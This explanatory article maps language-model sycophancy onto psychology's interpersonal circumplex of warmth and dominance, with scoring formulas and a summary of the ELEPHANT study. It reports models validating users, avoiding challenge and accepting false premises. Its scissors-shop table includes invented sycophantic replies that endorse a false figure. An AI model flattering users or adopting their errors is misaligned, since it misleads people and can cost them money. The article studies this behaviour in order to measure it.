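# The interpersonal circumplex applied to language models: warmth, dominance and sycophancy

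## What is the interpersonal circumplex?

The interpersonal circumplex is a model from personality psychology that arranges the ways people behave towards one another around a circle with two axes. The vertical axis is dominance, which runs from taking charge and asserting oneself at the top to submitting at the bottom. The horizontal axis is warmth, which runs from friendly and caring on the right to cold and distant on the left. Bossing, comforting, sulking and pleading each have a place on the circle, as a mixture of dominance and warmth. Psychologists have used the model since the 1950s to describe people's behaviour, motives and lasting traits.

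The interpersonal circumplex may also describe language models. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. ChatGPT and Claude are assistants that run on such models. Developers often adjust a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as friendly replies, until its own replies become more like them. A common fault of these assistants is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or yielding to a user when accuracy or good advice calls for something else. For example, a user insists on the wrong date for a battle, and the model, which had the date right, apologises and adopts the error. This looks like warm and submissive behaviour, which belongs in the lower right of the circle. Whether measurements confirm this depends on how the circle is defined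 and how behaviour is scored on it.

### From Leary's circle to Wiggins's adjectives

Timothy Leary published the interpersonal circle in *Interpersonal Diagnosis of Personality* (1957), where he credits its basic design to work he did in 1948 and 1949 with Hubert Coffey, Mervin Freedman and Abel Ossorio. They brought dozens of people together in small groups, some for psychotherapy and some for ordinary discussion, and recorded what happened. Three judges then independently described what each person did to the others. Transitive verbs such as "insult", "challenge" and "help" suited the actions best, while adjectives suited what people said about themselves and each other. The list grew to several hundred terms. The team merged each adjective with the matching verb, folded rare and violent terms into milder ones, and ended with sixteen basic themes, lettered A to P.

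All sixteen themes seemed to involve power or affection. Nurturing behaviour looked like a blend of strength and affection, and distrust like a blend of weakness and hostility, so the clinicians arranged the themes in a circle with power as the vertical axis and affection as the horizontal. They used sixteen categories for practical reasons. With more, the judges could not reliably tell neighbouring categories apart, and with only four they lost shades of meaning that mattered to them. The statistical tests came after this sorting, and Leary reports that they confirmed the order of the themes but found the spacing between them uneven.

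Leary also scaled each theme by intensity, from a mild and useful form near the centre to a rigid and damaging one at the rim. Another ring on his diagram recorded what each behaviour tends to provoke in other people (managing provokes obedience, for instance). Later theorists developed this idea into complementarity.

The broader names for the axes, agency and communion, come from David Bakan, who proposed them in 1966 as the two basic modes of human life. *Agentic and Communal Social Motives* (Locke, 2015) describes how psychologists now use the terms. Agentic motives concern status, influence and standing out from others, while communal motives concern caring for others, cooperating and connecting with them. Wanting to appear confident is agentic, wanting to feel connected is communal, and wanting to express oneself openly is both. Locke acknowledges that these concepts are broad. Agency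 can be divided into competence and dominance, and communion into sociability and morality. These distinctions matter for language models, because a model can be very competent without being domineering, and sociable without being honest.

Jerry Wiggins turned the clinicians' circle into a standard instrument. According to Yik (2010), in *Affect and interpersonal behaviors*, he built his 1979 model from the interpersonal adjectives in a master pool that Lewis Goldberg had compiled, and developed the Interpersonal Adjective Scales alongside it. The scales once had 128 adjectives. *Psychometric and Geometric Characteristics of the Revised Interpersonal Adjective Scales (IAS-R)* describes how Wiggins and his colleagues halved that number by estimating each adjective's position on the circle and selecting items by position. The test publisher PAR sells the 64-item version with an eight-point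 answer scale, from "extremely inaccurate" to "extremely accurate". It includes a glossary because some of the adjectives are unfamiliar, such as "ironhearted", "boastless" and "unsly".

### The eight octants

Wiggins used eight 45-degree sectors, called octants, and coded each with a pair of Leary's letters. Angles run counterclockwise from the warm end of the horizontal axis. The table lists Wiggins's names for the octants, as given in *A Brief Assessment of the Interpersonal Circumplex* (Markey and Markey, 2009), beside Leary's older names for the same sectors. The last column gives an irritating example of each octant's behaviour because it draws on the *Interpersonal Sensitivities Circumplex* (Hopwood and colleagues, 2011), a questionnaire about other people's annoying habits.

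| Octant | Centre | Blend | Wiggins's name | Leary's name | A behaviour that may annoy others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM | 0° | warm | Warm-Agreeable | Cooperative-Overconventional | tries to get close very fast |
| NO | 45° | warm, dominant | Gregarious-Extraverted | Responsible-Hypernormal | shows off |
| PA | 90° | dominant | Assured-Dominant | Managerial-Autocratic | gives orders |
| BC | 135° | cold, dominant | Arrogant-Calculating | Competitive-Narcissistic | disregards others' feelings |
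| DE | 180° | cold | Cold-Hearted | Aggressive-Sadistic | does not want to be friends |
| FG | 225° | cold, submissive | Aloof-Introverted | Rebellious-Distrustful | will not engage in conversation |
| HI | 270° | submissive | Unassured-Submissive | Self-Effacing-Masochistic | cannot assert themselves |
| JK | 315° | warm, submissive | Unassuming-Ingenuous | Docile-Dependent | avoids conflict at all costs |

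The two sets of names do not match everywhere. Leary's responsible helper at 45 degrees became a lively extravert in Wiggins's version, and his docile patient at 315 degrees became someone modest and without guile. The geometry stayed the same but the psychological meaning of some sectors changed, so whether a behaviour "is JK" depends a little on whose questionnaire is used.

Leary's names for LM and JK come closest to describing a human sycophant. Each name joins a useful behaviour to its rigid excess, cooperation to overconventionality and docility to dependence. He treats both as ways of coping, and titles his chapters on them "Adjustment Through Cooperation" and "Adjustment Through Docility". In his theory, people use interpersonal behaviour to ward off anxiety and protect their self-esteem, and maladjustment begins when someone uses a narrow range of it compulsively, whatever the situation.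 On this account, the overconventional person's agreeing is a problem only because they can't respond differently when the situation calls for it. Leary noticed a resemblance to the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who had described active and passive forms of compulsive conformity and called the passive form "compulsive acceptance".

In the first twenty hours of therapy, one of Leary's patients produced 820 docile-dependent actions towards the therapist and 260 confident or self-admiring ones, which made the patient much more trusting and compliant than the average patient. Over the next twenty hours, the patient grew disappointed and distrustful, and moved to the cold side of the circle. A position on the circle summarises someone's behaviour with a particular partner over a period of time, and it can change.

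Excessive warmth is hard to put into words. Leary remarked that English has plenty of terms for excessive hostility but seems to imply that nobody can be too affectionate. *Development and Validation of a German Interpersonal Sensitivities Circumplex (ISC-G)* describes a similar difficulty, decades later, in translating Hopwood's questionnaire. The original items worked badly in German, chiefly because the scales for the warm octants were unreliable, so the team made the items stronger. For example, "tells me they love me" became "tells me they love me all the time". Even with these changes, the 1,519 participants reported being bothered quite often by controlling people and only slightly by warm or warm-submissive ones. If users react to software in the same way, they may complain about a bossy assistant well before they complain about a fawning one.

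The definition of sycophancy refers to accuracy and good advice, but neither axis of the circumplex measures truth. A person who warmly accepts an accurate correction may occupy exactly the same point as one who warmly accepts a false correction. The circumplex can therefore describe how a model yields, but someone still has to check separately whether it should have yielded.

Leary also separated how a person acts, as observers rate it, from how the person describes himself, and kept both apart from fantasies and ideals, although he scored all of them on the same circle. A patient who tells a group "I am a responsible person" describes himself as responsible, but the others may well experience the remark as a claim to superiority, in which case it receives a different code as behavior than as self-description.

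### From eight scores to one point

A questionnaire gives each person eight octant scores. Researchers usually standardise them first, so that 0 is the average of the comparison group and 1 is one standard deviation above it. To reduce the eight scores to two, they weight each octant by how far it points up (the sine of its angle) and how far it points right (the cosine). With the weights that Markey and Markey take from Wiggins, the formulas are:

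Dominance = 0.3 × [PA − HI + 0.707 × (BC + NO − FG − JK)]

Warmth = 0.3 × [LM − DE + 0.707 × (NO + JK − BC − FG)]

The octants on an axis count fully towards that axis. The four diagonal octants count towards both axes with a weight of 0.707, the sine and cosine of 45 degrees. Leary published nearly the same formulas in 1957, with 0.7 instead of 0.707 and no multiplier in front. Pooling the octants also makes the scores more reliable. Each octant in Markey and Markey's 32-item questionnaire has only four items. In their first sample, the octants had an average reliability (the consistency of a score, with a maximum of 1) of about .64, while the two axis scores reached .85 and .86.

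Take an invented person with these standardised scores: PA −0.5, BC −0.8, DE −1.0, FG −0.3, HI 0.4, JK 0.9, LM 1.1, NO 0.2.

For dominance, PA minus HI is −0.9. The diagonal octants add up to −0.8 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.9 = −1.2, and multiplying that by 0.707 gives −0.85. The sum of −0.9 and −0.85 is −1.75, and multiplying it by 0.3 gives a dominance score of −0.52.

For warmth, LM minus DE is 2.1. The diagonal octants add up to 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.2, or 1.56 after weighting. The total is 3.66, and 0.3 times that is 1.10.

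The person is therefore clearly warmer than average and somewhat more submissive. The two numbers are the coordinates of a point, and an arrow from the centre to that point has a direction and a length. The direction is the arctangent of dominance divided by warmth. Here the ratio is −0.52 / 1.10 = −0.48, and its arctangent is about −26 degrees, or 334 degrees measured counterclockwise from the warm end. (Markey and Markey print the ratio inverted, which would measure the angle from the top of the circle.) Points on opposite sides of the centre can have the same ratio, so one adds 180 degrees whenever warmth is negative. The length, by Pythagoras, is √(1.10² + 0.52²) = 1.22.

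The angle describes the person's style and the length describes how pronounced that style is. For somebody very near the centre, the angle means almost nothing, because a trivial change in one answer could turn it by 180 degrees. Octant labels are similarly sensitive near their borders. At 334 degrees, the invented person falls in JK, the warm-submissive octant, but is only three degrees from the border with LM. Slightly less submissive answers would have changed the label to "warm".

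Lengths are comparable only between studies that use the same multiplier. The University of Idaho's *SPSS CSIV32 Scoring* and *CSIE Scoring*, two scripts for other circumplex questionnaires, use 0.25 instead of Wiggins's 0.3. This leaves the angle at 334 degrees but reduces the length to 1.01. If the eight scores are plotted in order around the circle, an ideal profile forms a single cosine wave, and with a multiplier of 0.25 the length equals the height of the best-fitting wave. In this example, a wave of height 1.01 that peaks at 334 degrees is within 0.2 of all eight scores.

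The scripts also calculate elevation and goodness of fit. Elevation is the average of the eight scores, which is zero in the example. A high elevation can mean that the respondent said yes to everything. Goodness of fit is the share of the variation among the eight scores that the cosine wave accounts for, and is 0.98 in the example. The German study applied the same method to the correlations between its octants and other traits, and interpreted an angle only where the fit was at least 0.70.

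These checks matter because reducing eight octant scores to two numbers loses information. Leary conceded that the single point keeps the general tendency but loses the fluctuations around it. Opposite octants cancel, so his patient's 260 self-admiring actions (BC) count directly against the 820 docile ones (JK). Someone who alternates between giving orders and giving in may land at the centre, just like someone who does neither. A language model that lectures half its users and gives in to the other half would get the same harmless-looking score.

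### What makes it a circumplex

When psychologists call a set of traits a circumplex, they claim that the traits spread all the way around a circle and that the angle between any two of them predicts how strongly they correlate. This is a stronger claim than saying that the traits can be described with two axes. Height and income could serve as two axes, for example, but nobody expects other traits to fill a circle around them.

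The prediction is exact if warmth (W) and dominance (D) vary equally and are uncorrelated, which may or may not hold in real people. A trait at angle θ is then the blend W cos θ + D sin θ. Two traits at angles α and β correlate at cos α cos β + sin α sin β, which equals cos(α − β), the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbouring octants should correlate at .71, octants at right angles at zero, and opposite octants at −1.

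Real questionnaires show this pattern in weaker form. Markey and Markey publish all the correlations between their eight scales for a first sample of about 250 adults from Oregon. Averaging these correlations by the distance between scales gives the following.

| Angle between octants | Ideal correlation | Average in Markey and Markey's first sample |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | .71 | .39 |
| 90° | 0 | −.01 |
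| 135° | −.71 | −.34 |
| 180° | −1 | −.55 |

Much of the shortfall comes from random error in the short scales, which weakens their correlations. The standard correction for a reliability of .64 would strengthen the averages to roughly .61, −.53 and −.86. Markey and Markey tested only whether the correlations fell in the predicted order, with neighbouring octants correlating more highly than octants at right angles, those more highly than octants 135 degrees apart, and so on. Eight scales yield 288 such comparisons, and 287 came out as predicted in that first sample. None of the 40,320 ways of shuffling the labels did better. In a later sample of 100 people, 276 of the 288 comparisons came out as predicted. The right order is weaker evidence than a match to the exact cosines would be, but two arbitrary axes would not produce it.

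This claim can be tested on a new behaviour. If deference in a language model sits at 315 degrees, it should rise with both friendliness and unassertiveness, fall as arrogance rises, and have almost no relation to showing off at 45 degrees. A correlation with warmth is not enough to place a behaviour on the circle if the rest of the expected pattern is missing. A place on the circle also doesn't fully describe a behaviour. *Interpersonal Variability in Dependent Personality* reports support, from samples of 921 and 472 people, for dividing human dependency into three directions on the circle, so Leary's "dependent" covers more than one style.

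Any two perpendicular axes describe the points on a perfect circle equally well, and psychologists use dominance and warmth because they find them meaningful. Extraversion and agreeableness, two of the "Big Five" traits in the most widely used general model of personality, describe roughly the same plane with the axes rotated by 45 to 60 degrees. Markey and Markey placed extraversion at 43 degrees on the circle and agreeableness at 317. Agreeableness in the Big Five sense is therefore a mixture of warmth and submissiveness, so a high score on an agreeableness questionnaire does not show that a language model is warm without also being submissive.

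## Are warmth and dominance independent in people?

In Markey and Markey's data, octants at right angles on the circle were almost uncorrelated, so a warm person was about as likely to be dominant as a cold one. If this holds generally, people can be very kind without being submissive. However, psychologists chose the items in the circumplex questionnaires partly to produce this result. On other measures, warmer people tend to describe themselves as slightly more assertive.

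### How the choice of items affects the correlation

Yik and Russell (2004), in *On the relationship between circumplexes*, recount that Wiggins's adjective scales went through extensive development before they formed a circumplex. Part of that work was choosing adjectives by their position on the circle, which can change the correlation between two scales without any change in the people who answer them.

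Suppose that warmth (W) and dominance (D) really are uncorrelated and vary equally. A psychologist makes a warmth scale out of "kind" (0°) and "outgoing" (45°), and a dominance scale out of "forceful" (90°) and "lively" (also 45°). The adjectives at 45° contain equal parts of warmth and dominance, so each scale picks up some of the other trait:

Warmth scale = W + 0.71 × (W + D) = 1.71W + 0.71D

Dominance scale = D + 0.71 × (W + D) = 0.71W + 1.71D

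These two scales correlate at .71. If the psychologist adds "modest" (315°) to the warmth scale and "arrogant" (135°) to the dominance scale, the unwanted dominance in the first and the unwanted warmth in the second cancel out, and the correlation drops to zero.

In a perfect circumplex, the correlation between any two octants depends only on the angle between them, and the standard formulas then always produce uncorrelated scores for warmth and dominance. A questionnaire that passes this strict test is therefore not independent evidence that the two traits are unrelated. It does show that people differ in all the ways the circle describes, including as friendly leaders and as cold followers. If warmth always came with submission, nobody would fit the warm-dominant octant.

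Real scales only approximate the ideal circle. Gaines, Panter and colleagues (1997) compared several structures for Wiggins's original and revised scales and found that a looser "quasi-circumplex" fitted better than a perfect circle.

### Correlations from a measure without a circle

Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016), in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, asked 1,808 people in six countries, most of them students, to rate themselves on 28 traits. The researchers chose the adjectives that earlier studies of agency and communion had used most often. Each item was a five-point scale between opposites, such as "very friendly" and "very unfriendly". They kept the 20 items that best fitted four narrower scales: assertiveness and competence, which make up agency, and warmth and morality, which make up communion. This selection sharpened the differences between the scales but did not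 force the items into a circle.

| Sample | People | Agency and communion | Assertiveness and warmth | Competence and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 670 | .22 | .13 | .25 |
| France | 250 | .27 | .14 | .34 |
| Australia | 140 | .26 | .10 | .44 |
| Poland | 364 | .35 | .17 | .45 |
| China | 244 | .54 | .36 | .52 |
| USA | 140 | .41 | .15 | .54 |
| All | 1,808 | .33 | .17 | .40 |

The broad dimensions overlap, but much of the overlap comes from competence. People who called themselves capable also tended to call themselves honest and fair. Assertiveness and warmth, the scales closest to the two axes of the circumplex, correlated at only .17. In Australia and the USA, the correlation was too small to distinguish from zero. Abele and colleagues interpreted only correlations above .22, at which two scales share about 5 per cent of their variance. Correcting the .17 for random error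 in the scales raises it to about .23.

China is the exception, with a correlation of .36. The correlations between all the scales were generally highest there, so Chinese respondents may have had a stronger tendency to rate themselves as good or bad on everything. The same tendency could account for some of the correlation elsewhere, because one end of every item is a compliment. It is hard to say whether assertive people are a little warmer or whether people who like themselves rate themselves highly on both traits. Either way, these data don't support the idea that warm people are generally submissive.

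A correlation near zero can also hide a curved relationship. *How Orthogonal Are the Big Two of Social Perception?* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*) proposes that people see others with average agency as warmest, and those with very high or very low agency as less warm. If warmth falls equally on both sides, the correlation is exactly zero even though agency strongly affects how warm someone seems. This proposal concerns impressions of others, while Abele's data are self-descriptions, so the two don't contradict each other. The proposal also implies that a very submissive person may seem less warm than someone who occasionally insists on something.

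### Where the Big Five fall on the circle

Extraversion and agreeableness are rotated relative to dominance and warmth, and splitting each trait in two helps explain why. In *Between Facets and Domains*, DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson analysed 481 people's scores on 75 narrow personality scales and found two distinct but correlated "aspects" within each of the Big Five. Extraversion consists of assertiveness and enthusiasm, and agreeableness consists of compassion and politeness. Compassion means caring about other people's feelings, while politeness is more about respecting their wishes and not being pushy.

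DeYoung and colleagues later predicted that these four aspects would match octants of the circle, in *Unifying the aspects of the big five, the interpersonal circumplex* (2013). They also predicted that measures of affiliation, the tendency to seek and enjoy close bonds, would fall between enthusiasm and compassion. Three samples, of 469, 294 and 409 people, strongly supported both predictions. *Mapping the interpersonal domain* (Barford, Zhao and Smillie, 2015) reported a compatible result from 206 people. After Procrustean rotation, which turns one set of results to match another as closely as possible, assertiveness lined up with dominance and compassion with warmth.

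The table gives the ideal positions of the traits if the four aspects occupy neighbouring octants. Each broad trait lies halfway between its two aspects, and, for illustration, affiliation is placed halfway between enthusiasm and compassion. The last two columns give the warmth and dominance in one unit of each trait, which are the cosine and sine of its angle.

| Trait | Ideal angle | Warmth | Dominance |
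|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Extraversion | 67.5° | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Enthusiasm | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Affiliation | 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Compassion | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Agreeableness | 337.5° | 0.92 | −0.38 |
| Politeness | 315° | 0.71 | −0.71 |

In everyday speech, "warmth" can mean affiliation, compassion or agreeableness. On the circle, affiliation contains some dominance, compassion contains none, and agreeableness contains some submissiveness.

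Agreeableness lies 22.5 degrees below the warmth axis in this layout. *PsychAdapter*, a method for making language models write like people with particular traits, uses the same angle to convert between the two pairs of axes. Raising a trait at this angle by one unit has these effects:

Change in warmth = cos(−22.5°) = +0.92

Change in dominance = sin(−22.5°) = −0.38

Dominance therefore falls by about 0.4 for every unit of warmth gained, although the two axes are independent. To become one unit warmer without losing dominance, someone would need to gain 0.92 units of agreeableness and 0.38 of extraversion.

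The size of the effect depends heavily on the angle. Markey and Markey placed agreeableness at 317 degrees, which is 43 degrees below the warmth axis. One unit of agreeableness would then add 0.73 units of warmth and remove 0.68 units of dominance. Questionnaires may give different angles because they mix the aspects of agreeableness in different proportions. The larger the share of politeness items in an agreeableness scale, the closer its angle should be to 315 degrees.

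The small positive correlation between assertiveness and warmth would reduce the effect but not remove it. If warmth and dominance correlated at .17, people one standard deviation higher on a trait 22.5 degrees below the warmth axis would be about 0.24 standard deviations less dominant on average, instead of 0.38.

All these figures describe how people differ from one another. Training changes a single system, whose traits may not shift together in the same way. If training examples teach a language model to be agreeable in the human sense, it should lose some dominance, but if they teach only compassion, its dominance should not change.

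### Three ways that warmth could rise

Someone who measures only warmth before and after a change can't tell which of at least three plausible patterns occurred. Each pattern predicts a different result for dominance.

| Pattern | Warmth | Dominance | Desirable traits outside the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure warmth | rises | stays the same | stay the same |
| Warm submissiveness | rises | falls | stay the same |
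| General desirability | rises | rises | rise |

Groups of people can differ in warmth without differing in dominance. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men* reports that women's language in Facebook posts was warmer than men's but no less assertive. Earlier research had often described women's language as both warmer and less direct, so the study scored the topics people wrote about for both affiliation and assertiveness.

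Warm submissiveness is the pattern derived above for agreeableness. Politeness and compassion should rise by about the same amount, and assertiveness should fall. If enthusiasm also rose strongly, the pattern would look less like warm submissiveness, because enthusiasm contains as much dominance as warmth.

General desirability raises every trait that people admire. These include assertiveness, which is usually a compliment, and traits such as conscientiousness and emotional stability that have no place on the circle. Psychologists have long known that scores on the Big Five correlate in roughly this way, but they disagree about why. DeYoung, in *A Psychobiological Framework for Personality Psychology*, groups agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability into a broader trait called Stability, and extraversion and openness into another called Plasticity. He has hypothesised that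 Stability is linked to serotonin and Plasticity to dopamine. A 2019 post on the blog Replication Index, *when personality psychologists are high*, criticises personality psychologists for turning to biological explanations when the way people answer questionnaires could produce some of these correlations.

Both explanations could be partly right, because most words for personality describe and judge at once. People use "firm" to praise behaviour similar to what they criticise as "pushy". *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex* introduces this problem with a distinction from the philosopher R. M. Hare, for whom calling a strawberry sweet describes it and calling it good evaluates it. When researchers control for the evaluative part of trait words, two factors remain that resemble the axes of the interpersonal circumplex but are somewhat broader. The circumplex therefore contains more than a general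 judgement of who is nice, although a questionnaire score can still include that judgement.

The patterns can also occur together. Suppose training makes a model more submissive and also makes it choose more flattering answers about itself. The first effect lowers its dominance score and the second raises it, so the score might not change, and the result would look like a rise in warmth alone. Checking a few desirable traits outside the circle would help detect this. If self-reported diligence and emotional stability also rose, the unchanged dominance score would be much weaker evidence that the model had not become more submissive.

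### Care for others without regard for oneself

Bakan, who introduced the terms agency and communion, also described what happens when one is not balanced by the other. Psychologists use the term unmitigated communion for communion that agency doesn't balance. People high in it focus on others to the exclusion of themselves and put others' needs and wishes too far ahead of their own. For example, someone might cancel their own medical appointment to help a friend choose curtains.

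A very warm person with average dominance cares a great deal about others and can still refuse a request. Unmitigated communion combines warmth with a failure to assert one's own needs, so it should lie below the warmth axis, towards 315 degrees. The Inventory of Interpersonal Problems, a questionnaire about recurring difficulties with other people, covers this part of the circle with a scale called "exploitable" in one version and "overly accommodating" in another. Both names describe people who keep giving in to their own detriment. Dependent personality disorder is a related clinical condition, and one of only two personality disorders that studies consistently link to problems on the warm side of the circle.

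Measurements of a related trait don't fit this picture well. *Healthy Selfishness and Pathological Altruism* reports how two questionnaires correlated with the circumplex in 891 people. Pathological altruism means helping others in ways that do harm, often to the helper. Its strongest positive correlations were with the arrogant-calculating octant (.18) and social dominance (.13). The arrogant-calculating octant is directly opposite warm submissiveness, so the first correlation should be negative if pathological altruism were simply warm submissiveness. Pathological altruism also correlated at −.14 with cold-heartedness, so people who scored high on it were slightly warmer than average but not more submissive. All the correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance. Pathological altruism is also a different concept from unmitigated communion, so the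 result is a reason for caution about placing self-sacrifice on the circle by its description alone.

Healthy selfishness, a reasonable respect for one's own needs, correlated at .33 with social vitality and at −.20 with being quiet and reserved. The study interprets this pattern as a friendly and assertive style.

### What the two axes leave out

Many social psychologists use a different pair of dimensions, warmth and competence. In the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002, people judge a group by how well-meaning and how capable it seems. A stereotype can therefore be flattering on one dimension and insulting on the other, as when people regard the elderly as kind but not very able. Competence is different from dominance, although the model is easy to confuse with the circumplex because both have a warmth axis. For example, an accountant who quietly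 gets the figures right is competent without being dominant.

Assertiveness and competence correlated at .55 in Abele's data, so they share about 30 per cent of their variance. Abele and colleagues distinguish them as motivation and ability. A capable person could pursue a goal efficiently but may lack the ambition to want to. *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* cites several other studies in which competence formed a separate factor from agency, and one study that split agency into self-reliance and dominance. Researchers still disagree about which dimensions are fundamental. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues brought together the proponents of five competing models in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly work out where they agree and where they still disagree.

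Communion also divides into two parts, warmth and morality. Abele's warmth scale concerns affectionate relations with people, and its candidate adjectives included "friendly", "caring" and "empathetic". The morality scale concerns correct and principled relations, with candidates such as "honest", "fair" and "reliable". The two scales correlated at .56, which is high enough to explain why people often treat them as one thing, but most of the variance in each is separate. Self-esteem was related to morality but not to warmth. *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis* similarly distinguishes morality from sociability, the ability to cooperate and form connections.

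Some personality psychologists think honesty needs a major trait of its own. The HEXACO model has six broad traits instead of the Big Five's five, and the added one is honesty-humility. ACT's *Models of Personality as Organizing Structures for Behavior* defines it as adherence to principles of honesty, fairness and ethical behaviour. Replication Index's *A Big-5 Model of the Hexaco-100 Items* (2020) explains that the Big Five includes morality, kindness and modesty in a single broad agreeableness trait. Honesty-humility is directly relevant to sycophancy because people who would flatter someone to get a favour score low on the sincerity part of it.

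Barford and colleagues found that honesty-humility lined up with politeness, the aspect that ideally sits in the warm-submissive octant. This makes some sense, since modest people don't boast or push others around. But it means that a trait opposed to insincere flattery points towards the same part of the circle as Leary's docile and dependent patients. A trait's direction also doesn't show how much of the trait lies in the plane, and much of honesty may lie outside it. Two employees who speak gently and never give orders might both sit at 315 degrees, even if one would politely tell the boss that his bad business plan will lose money and the other would congratulate him on it.

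## Where do flattery, deference, assertiveness and refusal fall on the circle?

Suppose a user sends an assistant this message: "I'm putting my £30,000 savings into a shop that sells only left-handed scissors. Half of all people are left-handed, so it can't fail. Please help me plan it." Only about one person in ten is left-handed, and the shop would be risky even if the figure were right. The table gives six invented replies and the octant that seems to fit each best.

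| Type of reply | Reply | Octant | Corrects the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm correction | "I can see how excited you are, and I want this to work for you. But only about one person in ten is left-handed. Keep your savings where they are, and let's redo the sums together." | NO, 45° | yes |
| Blunt correction | "Wrong. It's one in ten, as a minute's research would have told you. Don't do this." | BC, 135° | yes |
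| Cold compliance | "Plan below. Customer base: 50% of the population." | FG, 225° | no |
| Timid correction | "Sorry to be a nuisance, and you probably have better figures than I do, but might it be closer to one in ten?" | JK, 315° | yes |
| Apologetic surrender | "Sorry, I was going to query that figure, but you know this trade much better than I do. Half it is! I do hope the plan below is all right." | JK, 315° | no |
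| Effusive praise | "What a brilliant idea! You've spotted what every other shopkeeper has missed. Sign the lease today and order twice as many scissors as you think you need!" | NO, 45° | no |

These placements are judgements by eye, and a panel of raters might move some of them by an octant, but the three replies that leave the false figure uncorrected are far apart on the circle. The apologetic surrender is in the warm-submissive octant, where one would expect a sycophant. The effusive praise is more dominant because it is exuberant and gives orders. The cold compliance gives the user the same wrong number, but it is on the other side of the circle and few people would call it fawning.

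Good and bad replies can also fall in the same octant of the circle. A warm correction shares an octant with effusive praise, and a timid correction shares one with giving in to the user.

Flattery belongs on the warm side, and it sits higher the more forcefully the model delivers it. Deference belongs in the lower half and can be warm or cold, depending on the model's manner. Assertiveness belongs in the upper half and can also be warm or cold. A timid correction is harder to place because its wording is submissive but the model keeps its own answer, so it hasn't deferred in the sense that matters for accuracy. Anyone who scores dominance in a language model has to decide whether to score the wording or the outcome.

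### ELEPHANT and the two kinds of face

Researchers have divided sycophancy into parts without using the circumplex, and some of these parts seem to resemble its axes. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to present to others. Later writers divided face into positive face, the wish for approval, and negative face, the wish to be free from imposition. *ELEPHANT* defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, either by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge.

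On the circumplex, affirming someone resembles warmth, and not imposing on them resembles low dominance. This interpretation is not from the study, which measured four behaviours in 11 language models. The figures for the first three come from 3,027 requests for personal advice that also had human answers.

| Behaviour | What counts as an instance | Models | People | Possible reading on the circle |
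|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | acknowledging the user's feelings or showing concern | 72% | 22% | warmth |
| Indirectness | making suggestions instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% | low dominance |
| Framing | working within the user's assumptions | 88% | 60% | unclear |
| Moral sycophancy | telling each side of a conflict, separately, that it is not at fault | 48% | not measured | unclear |

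The rates differ between versions of the work. The first version, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), covered eight models and reported a rate of indirect language of 87 per cent for the models, compared with 20 per cent for people.

Another language model, GPT-4o, made the yes-or-no judgements for the first three behaviours. It matched the majority verdict of three human annotators in 83 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the behaviour. The instructions it followed define each behaviour quite differently from ordinary sycophancy. "You might want to try..." counts as indirect, but "Study harder next time" does not, so the timid correction would probably count as indirect even though it contains the right figure. Empathy counts as validation whether or not the user deserves it, so the warm correction would probably count as validating. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge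 that validation can comfort people and that indirectness is ordinary politeness in some cultures.

They dealt with this partly by choosing cases where affirmation is hard to defend. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, the models preserved face 46 percentage points more often than people did. The forum is a harsh standard, since its top comments validated the poster in only 7 per cent of cases, and an assistant could be much kinder without misleading anybody.

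The test of moral sycophancy doesn't require choosing a human standard. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. They then asked each model for a one-word verdict on both versions. A model with consistent standards, whatever they are, shouldn't find both people blameless, but on average the models did so in 48 per cent of pairs. One weakness is that a language model wrote half the stories.

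### Do the parts of ELEPHANT fit the circle?

If validation were pure warmth and indirectness pure submissiveness, they would lie at right angles on the circle and correlate at zero. Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of .19 in the models' answers to the advice questions, so a validating reply was only slightly more likely than any other to be indirect. The correlation in people's answers was similar, at .27. On a perfect circle, .19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, close to a right angle. Because both behaviours were common, the maximum possible correlation was about .70, but that is still well above what the study found.

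Accepting the user's framing correlated at .00 with validation and .13 with indirectness. A flat circle can't represent this pattern, because a behaviour unrelated to warmth would have to lie on the dominance axis, where it would correlate strongly with indirectness. Most of what the framing measure captures therefore seems to lie outside the dimensions of warmth and dominance. Noisy scoring probably doesn't explain the result, since GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators about as well on framing as on the other behaviours. This matters because accepting a false premise is the part of ELEPHANT closest to the scissors problem.

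These correlations describe replies that models already give, and training can make behaviours more strongly correlated. Cheng and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-8B, with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies with one marked as better. The table shows by how many percentage points the model exceeded the human rate on the advice questions. The trained versions answered a held-out subset of the questions.

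| Version of Llama-8B | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 73 | 30 |
| Trained towards human levels of validation | −12 | 36 | 27 |
| Trained towards human levels of indirectness | 6 | −4 | 18 |
| Trained towards human levels of framing | 53 | 67 | 32 |

Training on validation alone halved the excess indirectness, and training on indirectness alone removed nearly all of the excess validation. A plausible reason is that the training pairs were existing replies, which could differ in more than the intended respect. If the less comforting reply in a pair was usually also the more direct one, the model would have learned to be both less validating and more direct. So even when two axes are nearly independent across replies, training a model on one may shift the other.

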